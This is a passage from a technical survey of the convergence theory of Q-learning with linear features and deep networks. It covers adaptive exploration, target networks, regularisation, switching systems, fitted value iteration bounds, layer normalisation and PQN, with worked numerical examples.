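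Now let the learner explore with ε = 0.01, split equally between the two actions, and a large κ₀. If w is positive, "advance" looks better, and the learner takes it 99.5% of the time. It therefore spends 99.5% of its time in state 2, where updates shrink w. The average change in w is proportional to

1.995R − 0.394w

for positive w, outside a small region near zero. For R = 1 the weights now settle at w ≈ 5.06, which gives estimates of 5.1 and 10.1 against true values of 10. For R = −1 the expression is always negative, so the bad solution at 7.5 has disappeared. The one that remains is w ≈ −0.99, where the learner correctly prefers "reset".

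Meyn also simulated a seven-state version of Baird's example under ε-greedy exploration, with a reward in one state. With ε = 0.5, the weights converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, they became stable when ε was small enough. But when ε was very small, some directions in weight space appeared so rarely in the data that the pull along them nearly vanished, so learning along them would be slow.

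### A rate, but only to a bounded set

Liu and colleagues turned boundedness into a finite-time statement for the same exploration rule. They assume that uniformly random actions give a chain that can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period. For small enough ε, large enough κ₀ and steps of α/(t + t₀) with large enough t₀, they prove that from some time on

E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃,

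where the constants depend on the process and the features. With slower-shrinking steps, the effect of the starting weights fades faster than any power of t. The starting term has the same form as in the tabular theorem, but the last term does not shrink. It bounds the size of the weights and not their distance from any solution.

As in the tabular case, every update also changes the process that generates the data, but here there is no prior guarantee that the weights are bounded. The adaptive temperature also solves this problem. When the weight vector has length 1,000, a given change in the weights alters the action probabilities about a thousandth as much as it does at length 1. The drift in the data therefore stays in proportion to the relative change in the weights, even if the weights are large.

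Both theorems apply to the unmodified algorithm, without assuming that the features can represent Q⋆ or that the behaviour policy is nearly optimal. Neither guarantees that the weights converge to a point, or that the values at such a point are good.

### Two stable solutions, one of them bad

In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) showed that the missing claims can be false even when the features represent the optimal values exactly. Their example has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.75 and costs to be minimised. The first feature is Q⋆, the table of optimal action values for the real costs, and the second is the corresponding table for an invented set of costs. The weights (1, 0) therefore give Q⋆.

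With κ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.001, the projected Bellman equation has another stable solution near (0, 1). The optimal policy always takes action 1, but the greedy policy at the second solution takes action 0 in state 0. The invented costs equal the true costs on the two state-action pairs that this second policy uses. A learner following that policy therefore almost always sees data that fit the invented costs, and little in the data pushes its estimate away from the second solution. Based on the paper's numbers, the expected discounted cost from state 0 is 6.56 under the second policy and 2.92 under the optimal one.

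Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps from a starting point between the two solutions, and the runs split roughly equally between them. The residual gradient method has the same difficulty in this example because the mean squared Bellman error has two local minima. Choosing actions purely at random would solve the problem, because the correct solution would then be the only one and would attract the weights from every starting point. But the counterexamples show that purely random actions can make the weights diverge in other processes, and the data can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of process.

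Mehta and Meyn prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions when there is a single weight. With two weights, known results about the associated differential equation do not rule out the weights circling forever. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best.

### Changing the algorithm instead

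Other results allow a fixed behaviour policy but modify the update. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) reviews two that use a target network. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) used a slowly changing target network, projected the weights into a bounded region, and added regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Their algorithm converges, but to the solution of a regularised equation. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2023) combined a target network with truncation, which clips the estimates used in the targets to the range that true values can take. Their finite-sample guarantee holds up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the targets.

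Regularisation can also work alone. The regularised update is

w ← w + α(δφ(s, a) − ηw),

where η > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier paper by Lim and Lee proved that it converges when the features are non-negative and orthogonal, among other conditions. In their 2025 paper, Lim and Lee drop those conditions on the features and use neither a target network nor projection.

Their proof requires a condition on the average update, which is linear in w while the greedy policy stays the same. For every greedy policy, each row of the coefficient matrix must have a negative diagonal entry whose absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The largest error in any weight then shrinks, as the largest error in a table does. Tabular Q-learning meets the condition because the row for a state-action pair that receives a share d of the updates sums to at most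 −d(1 − γ). The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows, because each row has more entries. Regularisation subtracts η from every diagonal entry, so a large enough η always suffices. If no feature exceeds 1/√p in absolute value, where p is the number of features, η > 3 is enough.

The two-state process with one action, a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9 shows how these changes affect the answer. When both states are sampled equally, the closest fit to the true value of 10 in each state is w = 6, and the plain algorithm diverges from every starting point except w = −7.5.

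| Method | Limit of w | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain semi-gradient | none | diverge |
| Exact fits to frozen targets, truncated at ±10 | 6 | 6 and 12 |
| Regularised, η = 0.3 | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| Regularised, η = 0.5 | 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Regularised, η = 3 | 0.54 | 0.5 and 1.1 |

The regularised limit is 1.5/(η − 0.2), so the penalty that stabilises the weights also determines their limit. Truncation does well here, but largely by luck. With no rewards, w = 0 is exactly right, yet a run started at any positive w climbs to the truncation limit and settles at 5.4 and 10.8. Lim and Lee also give an example in which their condition holds and Q-learning converges, but the resulting policy is not optimal.

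### Switching systems

Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, treat the average recursion as a linear system whose matrix changes from step to step. The maximum in the target prevents the recursion from being linear, but the difference between two maxima is always some weighted average of the differences between matching entries. If e is the distance of the weights from a solution of the projected Bellman equation, each average update therefore has the form

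e ← Ae,

where A depends on the step size, the features, the sampling frequencies and a policy that may mix actions. Each deterministic policy gives one matrix, and a policy that mixes actions gives a weighted average of them.

The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, every sequence shrinks e. Lee and Lim then build a norm in which every matrix contracts. They choose β between the joint spectral radius and 1 and set

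‖x‖² = Σ β^(−2k) · max ‖Aₖ⋯A₁x‖₂²,

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and the maximum over all sequences of k matrices. Applying one matrix shifts the sum by one place, which multiplies the norm by at most β. So Q-learning with linear features sometimes does have a contraction, in a norm that depends on the problem. The solution is then unique, and for independent samples the remaining noise is a martingale difference.

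The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the real algorithm produces only some of the possible sequences. Checking it directly is also hard, because 20 states with two actions each already give about a million deterministic policies.

The same framework separates Q-learning from projected value iteration, which fits each new set of targets exactly. With one weight and one action, write λ for the factor by which projected value iteration multiplies w, and v for the average squared feature. The average Q-learning update then multiplies w by

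1 − αv(1 − λ).

This gives convergence when λ < 1 and the step is small enough, while exact fitting also needs λ > −1.

Lee and Lim give an example in which only exact fitting converges. It has one state that leads to itself, no reward, a feature equal to 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Exact fitting multiplies w by 0.9 each time. Q-learning changes w by 0.5 × 10 × (9w − 10w) = −5w, so each update multiplies it by −4. Here v = 100, and the step size is far too large for such a large feature, so w overshoots as it would in gradient descent along a steep direction. Q-learning converges with any positive step size below 0.2, and a step size of 0.1 reaches the solution in one update.

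The converse example has two states that both lead to state 2, with features 1 and −10 and 99% of the samples from state 1. Both targets equal −9w. State 1, where the prediction is w, dominates the fit, so each exact fit multiplies w by −4.03 and the iteration diverges. A Q-learning step with α = 0.1 moves w about a fifth of the way towards that fit, to zero.

| Example | λ | v | Exact fitting | Q-learning converges for |
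|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, feature 10 | 0.9 | 100 | converges | α < 0.2 |
| Features 1 and −10 | −4.03 | 1.99 | diverges | α < 0.2 |
| Features 1 and 2, equal sampling | 1.08 | 2.5 | diverges | no α |

With several weights, a smaller step is not always a cure even if exact fitting converges, as Baird's example shows.

### How long to freeze the target

Target updates lie between these two methods. A period of one update between copies is plain Q-learning, and as the period grows each round approaches an exact fit. Lee's June 2026 paper gives conditions under which the average recursion converges to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation, without truncation, projection or regularisation. The features must be linearly independent, and the sampling must cover every state-action pair. The step size is constant and small enough for the regression on a frozen target to converge.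 The remaining conditions concern the joint spectral radius:

- If it is below 1 for projected value iteration, every sufficiently long period works. So does every sufficiently slow soft update, which moves the target a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights at each step.
- If it is below 1 for plain Q-learning, a period of one works. Soft updates with τ close to 1 also work, provided the target moves after the weights do.

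The conditions say nothing general about periods in between. For one weight and one action, a round of m updates multiplies w by

λ + (1 − αv)^m(1 − λ).

In the example with features 1 and −10 and α = 0.1, this factor is 0 for m = 1, −0.80 for m = 2 and −1.44 for m = 3, so freezing the target for three or more updates prevents convergence. In the example with feature 10 and α = 0.5, freezing the target for two updates changes the factor from −4 to 241 because the regression diverges. In Baird's example, by contrast, each round is close to a step of ordinary value iteration if the period is long enough, so the estimates converge. Baird's example has more weights than states and so falls outside Lee's assumptions, but Lee cites work by Che and colleagues that uses target networks in this setting.

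All of this concerns the average recursion. Lee treats sampled transitions as the same recursion with martingale-difference noise added, under the usual step-size conditions.

Noise affects the choice of period even in tabular Q-learning, where every period is stable in principle. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) treats each round as an inexact application of H. Each later round shrinks earlier errors by the factor γ, so accuracy matters most near the end.

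This suggests lengthening the rounds over time. If a round of K updates has an error proportional to 1/√K, the final error for a fixed total number of updates is smallest when the length of round n grows like γ^(−2n/3). At γ = 0.99, the length grows by 0.67% per round and doubles about every 103 rounds.

Weissmann and colleagues prove that this schedule reaches an expected error of ε with on the order of 1/(ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples, where ξ is a lower bound on the probability of updating any given pair. The bound for the best constant period is larger by a factor of about log(1/((1 − γ)ε)). Both are weaker than the best bound for ordinary Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy, which scales with 1/ξ and 1/(1 − γ)⁴. The theorem therefore shows how to schedule the copies, but not that freezing the target saves samples in the tabular case.

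They also trained a tabular learner on a grid world and a deep Q-network on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, using plain stochastic gradient descent. With short constant periods, training sometimes failed completely. With medium ones it progressed quickly and then levelled off, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Growing periods made training noticeably steadier, helping most when the initial period was short and doing no harm when it was long.

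## 2020 to 2026: proofs about deep Q-learning and what they assume

The stability conditions for linear features concern a fixed set of matrices, which a neural network lacks because its features change as it learns. Most proofs about deep Q-learning therefore treat the algorithm as fitted value iteration instead of tracking the weights. In round k, the network Qₖ is a regression fit to HQₖ₋₁, where H is the Bellman optimality operator and Qₖ₋₁ is the frozen target network. The proof then needs only the size of each round's regression error.

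### How errors pass from round to round

Let eₖ = Qₖ − HQₖ₋₁ be the regression error of round k. As with the frozen targets of a deep Q-network, each round shrinks the earlier error by γ and adds its own, so after K rounds

‖Q_K − Q⋆‖∞ ≤ γᴷ‖Q₀ − Q⋆‖∞ + Σ γᴷ⁻ᵏ‖eₖ‖∞.

If γ = 0.99 and every regression is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere, the regression errors can add up to 1, and an error made 69 rounds ago still has about half its original weight.

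The final error can be this large. In their survey of economic models of choice, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) note that if a constant c is added to the true values, a Bellman update changes the result by only (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, a table that is 1 too high everywhere stays where it is if every regression overshoots by 0.01.

That particular error does no harm because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but other errors of the same size can be harmful. If values are wrong by up to 1 in either direction, the greedy policy may choose an action that is 2 worse than the best at every step, which adds up to about 200 over the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the policy can be.

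### Data must cover what policies can reach

Regression controls the average squared error over the data, but the inequality above requires a bound on the largest error. The proofs connect the two by assuming that the data cover every state-action pair that some policy could reach.

The condition compares two distributions. Let d(x) be the share of the data that comes from state-action pair x. Let pₘ(x) be the probability of being at x after m steps from some starting distribution, under any sequence of policies. The m-step coverage coefficient is

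cₘ = the largest value, over all policies, of √(Σ pₘ(x)²/d(x)).

The coefficient equals 1 if the policies always reproduce the data distribution, is at most 1/√(smallest d), and is infinite if some policy can reach a pair that the data omit. In the earlier example, the network is wrong by 10 on one transition in a million, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01. If the transitions all come from different pairs, a policy that always returns to the pair with the error has a coefficient of 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.01 gives the true error of 10.

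Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, combine the coefficients into one weighted average, C = (1 − γ)² Σ mγᵐ⁻¹cₘ. If rewards are at most R in absolute value, the average loss of the final greedy policy is at most

(2γC/(1 − γ)²) · maxₖ ‖eₖ‖_d + 4γᴷ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)²,

where ‖·‖_d is the root-mean-square norm over the data. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the second term falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds. The runs of van Hasselt and colleagues had about 2,000 rounds, so that part is realistic. The first term multiplies the regression error by 19,800C. Even with perfect coverage, a guaranteed loss of 1 requires a root-mean-square error of 0.00005 in every round. Nobody can compute C for an Atari game.

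### Fitted value iteration with exact regression

Fan and colleagues' main theorem bounds the regression error. In each round, the algorithm draws n fresh, independent samples from one fixed distribution and finds the network with the smallest squared error on them. The networks use rectified linear units, and most of their weights are zero. The theorem also assumes completeness, meaning that for every network Q in the class, HQ is smooth enough for the class to approximate it well. This holds, for example, when rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state.

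The completeness assumption rules out the divergence examples of the 1990s. In the two-state process with estimates w and 2w, the targets at γ = 0.9 are 1.8w in both states, and the closest fit misses them by 0.72w and 0.36w. The error-propagation inequality still holds in this example, but each round adds an error that grows with w, so the inequality gives no fixed bound on the error.

For a problem with r state variables and smoothness b (roughly, b bounded derivatives), the average loss after n samples falls like n^(−b/(2b+r)), up to logarithms. With b = 2 and r = 8 the exponent is −1/6, so halving the loss takes 64 times as many samples. For the 28,224 pixels that a deep Q-network receives, the exponent would be about −1/14,000, which is too small to be useful. The rate improves if the functions have simpler structure. For example, if each is a sum of functions of one variable, the exponent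 with b = 2 is −2/5 for any r, and halving the loss takes 5.7 times as many samples. The theorem does not establish whether the values in an Atari game have such structure.

Halgryn and colleagues drop two of these assumptions. Their networks are fully connected, and their samples can depend on one another, provided the dependence fades exponentially with distance in the minibatch. This condition holds if dependence along the trajectory also fades exponentially and the sampler returns transitions in time order without repeats. The usual replay rule draws transitions uniformly with replacement, so they can repeat and appear out of order. Halgryn and colleagues propose drawing a contiguous block instead. In the balancing task CartPole, dependence faded slowly along the trajectory but much faster within minibatches from the block sampler.

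With smoothness 2 and 8 relevant dimensions, their bound falls like n^(−1/10) instead of n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many samples. This may overstate how much dependence slows convergence, because they estimate that n dependent samples are worth about n/log n independent ones, which would not change the exponent. The rate is slower because a term for the complexity of the network class appears squared in their bound, and a sharper proof might avoid that.

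The theorem also requires the noise in the targets to be independent of the state-action pair. The three-entry example violates this because the target is random for "try" but not for "wait". The theorem still assumes that the data come from one fixed policy and that the regression reaches its global minimum.

### Gradient training from a good start

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, analyse gradient descent itself, with momentum, minibatches and ε-greedy exploration. They assume that some setting W⋆ of the weights represents Q⋆ exactly and that the minibatches are independent samples. Near W⋆, the regression objective curves upwards in every direction. With enough data, each round then brings the weights closer to W⋆ by a factor of

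γ + c(1 − γ),

where c is a constant that rises with the amount of exploration. The error levels off at a floor of order C′|A|R/((1 − γ)²√N). Here N is the size of the replay buffer, |A| the number of actions and C′ a bound on how often the greedy action is not optimal. With N = 10⁶, 18 actions, C′ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this floor is 18, before an unspecified constant.

The starting weights must be within a constant times ρ‖W⋆‖/K of W⋆, where K is the number of neurons per layer and ρ measures the curvature at W⋆. For K = 512, this distance is 0.2% of the length of W⋆, times ρ and the constant. A random start in a large network is typically much further away. A reviewer objected to this condition, and Zhang and colleagues replied that it is the best available for such non-convex problems. The buffer size must also grow like K³, which is 134 million for K = 512.

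Zhang and colleagues conclude that more exploration allows for worse starting weights but slows convergence. The slowdown is tiny under the theorem, which requires c to be at most (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the factor therefore lies between 0.99 and 0.990001.

They tested their conclusions on one Atari game, Pong, with double Q-learning. The shortfall from the maximum score of 21 grew almost linearly with 1/√N for buffers of N = 400 to 2,500 transitions, which is far fewer than the usual million. Reducing the exploration rate ε from 1 to 0.01 gave the best final scores. With no exploration, the score rose fastest at first but ended lowest and was the least stable.

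### Splitting the error into six parts

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies deep V-learning, a relative of deep Q-learning that some robot-navigation systems use. The network assigns one value to each state, and the robot chooses actions by combining these values with a model that predicts the next state.

Its regression has a bias that Q-learning avoids. The target for a state averages over the actions the robot took, including exploratory ones. If the robot takes an action worth 10 less than the best one 5% of the time, the average target is 0.5 too low, even with unlimited data. If this recurs at each of 20 remaining steps with γ = 0.99, the value at the first step can be about 9 too low. In Q-learning, the action is an input to the network and the target uses the maximum over actions, so exploratory choices don't lower it.

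Kolomeytsev splits each round's error into parts from fitting, reused transitions, target construction, replay, action selection and exploration, and bounds the policy's loss by a weighted sum of them. Tasks last at most H steps (here H is a number, not the operator), and each state includes the number of steps left. The value with h steps left depends only on values with h − 1 left, so errors from more than H − 1 rounds ago have no effect, whereas discounting only shrinks their effect.

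The action-selection part is smaller than it first appears, because a small error in the estimated values changes the choice only where two actions are nearly tied, and the wrong choice there loses little value. If the chance that the gap between the two actions' values is below t is proportional to t, average errors of 0.01 reduce the value by on the order of 0.0001. Kolomeytsev proves that the exponent in this relation is the best possible.

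For fresh samples, approximate global minimisation and exact predictions of each action's value, the expected loss tends to zero as the data grow. For real replay and gradient descent, the result is conditional: the loss vanishes if all six parts do. The table compares these settings with the 2015 deep Q-network:

| | Network | Optimiser | Replay | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 1.7 million weights, convolutional | RMSProp, short rounds | Uniform draws from a million transitions | ε-greedy, ending at 0.1 |
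| Fan and colleagues | Sparse, size set by n | Exact global minimum | Fresh independent samples | Fixed distribution with full coverage |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Fully connected, size set by n | Exact global minimum | Dependent samples, in order and without repeats | Fixed policy with full coverage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fully connected, represents Q⋆ exactly | Gradient descent with momentum, from near W⋆ | Independent samples | ε-greedy on a prescribed schedule |
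| Kolomeytsev | One network per number of steps left | Approximate global minimum | Fresh samples from resets | ε-greedy, counted as an error |

None of the theorems covers the algorithm in the first row.

### Very wide networks are almost linear

Another way to handle gradient descent is to make the network so wide that its weights barely move. Take a network with m hidden units whose output is their sum divided by √m. To change the output by 1, it is enough for each unit to change by 1/√m. The curvature of the units then adds only about 1/√m to the output, or 1% for 10,000 units. During training the network therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀,

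Q_w(x) ≈ Q_w₀(x) + ∇Q_w₀(x)·(w − w₀).

This is linear function approximation with the network's gradients at initialization as features, so the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. Cai and colleagues used such networks to analyse temporal-difference learning in 2019, and Xu and Gu used them to analyse Q-learning in 2020.

Q-learning with linear features can diverge, so a convergence theorem for wide networks must also restrict the data or the update. Zhang and colleagues also object that the analysis needs impractically wide networks and a projection step, that its sample bounds can grow exponentially with the input dimension, and that it cannot explain why neural networks do better than linear features. Van Hasselt and colleagues simulated a case in which growing values changed the features until the growth stopped, which cannot happen when the features are fixed.

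### What a target network changes

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse target networks without assuming an exact fit in each round. They evaluate a fixed policy, so the target has no maximum, and they allow nonlinear networks and data from another policy. Two matrices describe the average update near a solution. A is the curvature of the regression, and B describes how the update responds to the frozen weights. Plain updates follow B − A, while exact fitting multiplies the error by A⁻¹B in each round. Plain updates can be unstable when exact fitting is stable.

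A small extension of the two-state process shows how. Both states lead to state 2, there are no rewards, and γ = 0.9. State 2 now has a second feature, so the value estimates for states 1 and 2 are w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂. These two weights can represent any pair of values, so fitting the targets exactly is ordinary value iteration, which converges. Plain updates still diverge when both states are sampled equally. At a step size of 0.1, the error spirals outwards and grows tenfold about every 300 updates. Freezing the target for up to nine updates does not stop the divergence, but freezing it for ten or more does.

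The period between copies must be long enough for the regression to make real progress. At a step size of 0.01, the example needs 89 updates per period instead of ten. If the step sizes shrink towards zero, any fixed period eventually becomes too short. Fellows and colleagues prove in general that, under the Robbins–Monro conditions, a target network with a fixed period converges only if plain updates would. The target network's benefit therefore depends on the constant step sizes that practitioners use.

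For a constant step size α and k updates per round, they bound the factor by which each round changes the average error by

gᵏ⁻¹T + (1 + gᵏ⁻¹)F.

Here g is the slowest rate at which the regression error shrinks per update, T the largest growth under one plain update, and F the largest growth under exact fitting. With F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and g = 0.99, the bound falls below 1 at k = 275. If F is 1 or more, the bound never falls below 1. On Baird's counterexample, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the weights diverged for k = 1, 5 and 10 and converged for k of 500 or more.

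Fellows and colleagues go further and claim that a suitable penalty makes F smaller than 1 in every process. The penalty is zero when the weights w equal their frozen copy w̄, so it does not move the solution. The original two-state example is a counterexample. Its average update is α(2.7w̄ − 2.5w), which drives w towards 1.08w̄. The penalty changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the first stays 0.2 above the second, and w still ends further from zero than w̄. The penalty can make F smaller than 1 only by making the second coefficient negative, and then the regression diverges.

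### Normalisation instead of a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, remove the target network and instead stabilise the features with layer normalisation, which subtracts a layer's average activation from each unit and divides by the standard deviation. In their theorem, they scale the normalised vector so that its length is at most 1 for every input.

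Giving all feature vectors length 1 limits how much an update to one state-action pair's estimate changes the next pair's. Without a target network, the gap between an estimate and its target never closes if each update raises the next pair's estimate by more than 1/γ times as much as the current pair's. If only the last layer learns and its features all have length 1, that ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs' feature vectors. The cosine is at most 1, which is less than 1/γ, so the gap always closes.

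The theorem uses a similar limit. Move the weights a small distance in some direction, and let a be the change in the current prediction and b the change in the next state's estimate. The update is stable in that direction if the average of γab − a² is negative, apart from a term due to the network's curvature. For any a,

γab − a² ≤ (γb/2)².

Normalisation bounds b by the distance moved in the last layer's weights, whatever data the algorithm uses. The right-hand side is therefore at most γ²/4 times that distance squared. A penalty on the last layer slightly stronger than γ²/4, with a small penalty on the other weights, makes the total negative. The curvature term shrinks like 1/√m for a layer of m units, so the method is stable for every width above some finite value that the theorem does not specify. With Robbins–Monro step sizes and weights confined to a bounded region, the mean-square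 error in the weights then tends to zero.

The penalty that guarantees convergence can make the value estimate far too low. With a single state, a reward of 1 per step, a feature vector of length 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but a penalty of 0.245 (γ²/4) makes the estimate settle at 1/(0.01 + 0.245) ≈ 3.9. Gallici and colleagues recommend using the penalty sparingly. Their experiments did not need it except on Baird's example, so the theorem does not cover the other experiments.

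The theorem is also stated for an update without the maximum over next actions. The inequality above does not depend on how the next action is chosen, so an extension to Q-learning seems plausible. The theorem requires smooth activation functions as well, but the practical network described in *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) applies normalisation before rectified linear units, which are not smooth.

### The parallelised Q-network

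The resulting algorithm, PQN, runs many copies of the environment at once and trains on the transitions they have just produced. It has no target network or large replay buffer. As in TD(λ), its targets average returns that use different numbers of observed rewards. On Atari, λ = 0.65 worked best and did much better than one-step targets. If we ignore exploration and the limited length of each batch, this setting multiplies the bootstrapped values by 0.972 on average instead of 0.99, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 36. Some of PQN's stability may therefore come from bootstrapping less, as in the experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues.

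On Baird's example, normalisation and the penalty together produced convergence. Most of the effect came from normalisation, and the penalty alone made little difference. The larger experiments compare PQN with established methods:

- On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO, a widely used method that learns a policy directly, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. It also beat double DQN for the same number of frames, with 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million.
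- On all 57 Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, after 100 million extra frames. Rainbow takes about three days per game, and PQN was roughly 50 times faster.
- In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN with a recurrent network reached 16% of the maximum score after a billion steps, against 15.3% for PPO.

The Atari results average only three runs per game. PQN reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. It did worst in games that are hard to explore, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to ε-greedy exploration.

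They also gave PQN a replay buffer of a million transitions, which left the final scores unchanged but made training take about six times as long. DQN's scores had fallen sharply without replay in the 2015 experiments, but DQN learned from a single stream of frames, while PQN's parallel environments supply varied data at every update. Normalisation mattered more on Atari. Layer normalisation raised scores significantly, whereas batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics from the whole minibatch, could lower them when applied throughout the network.
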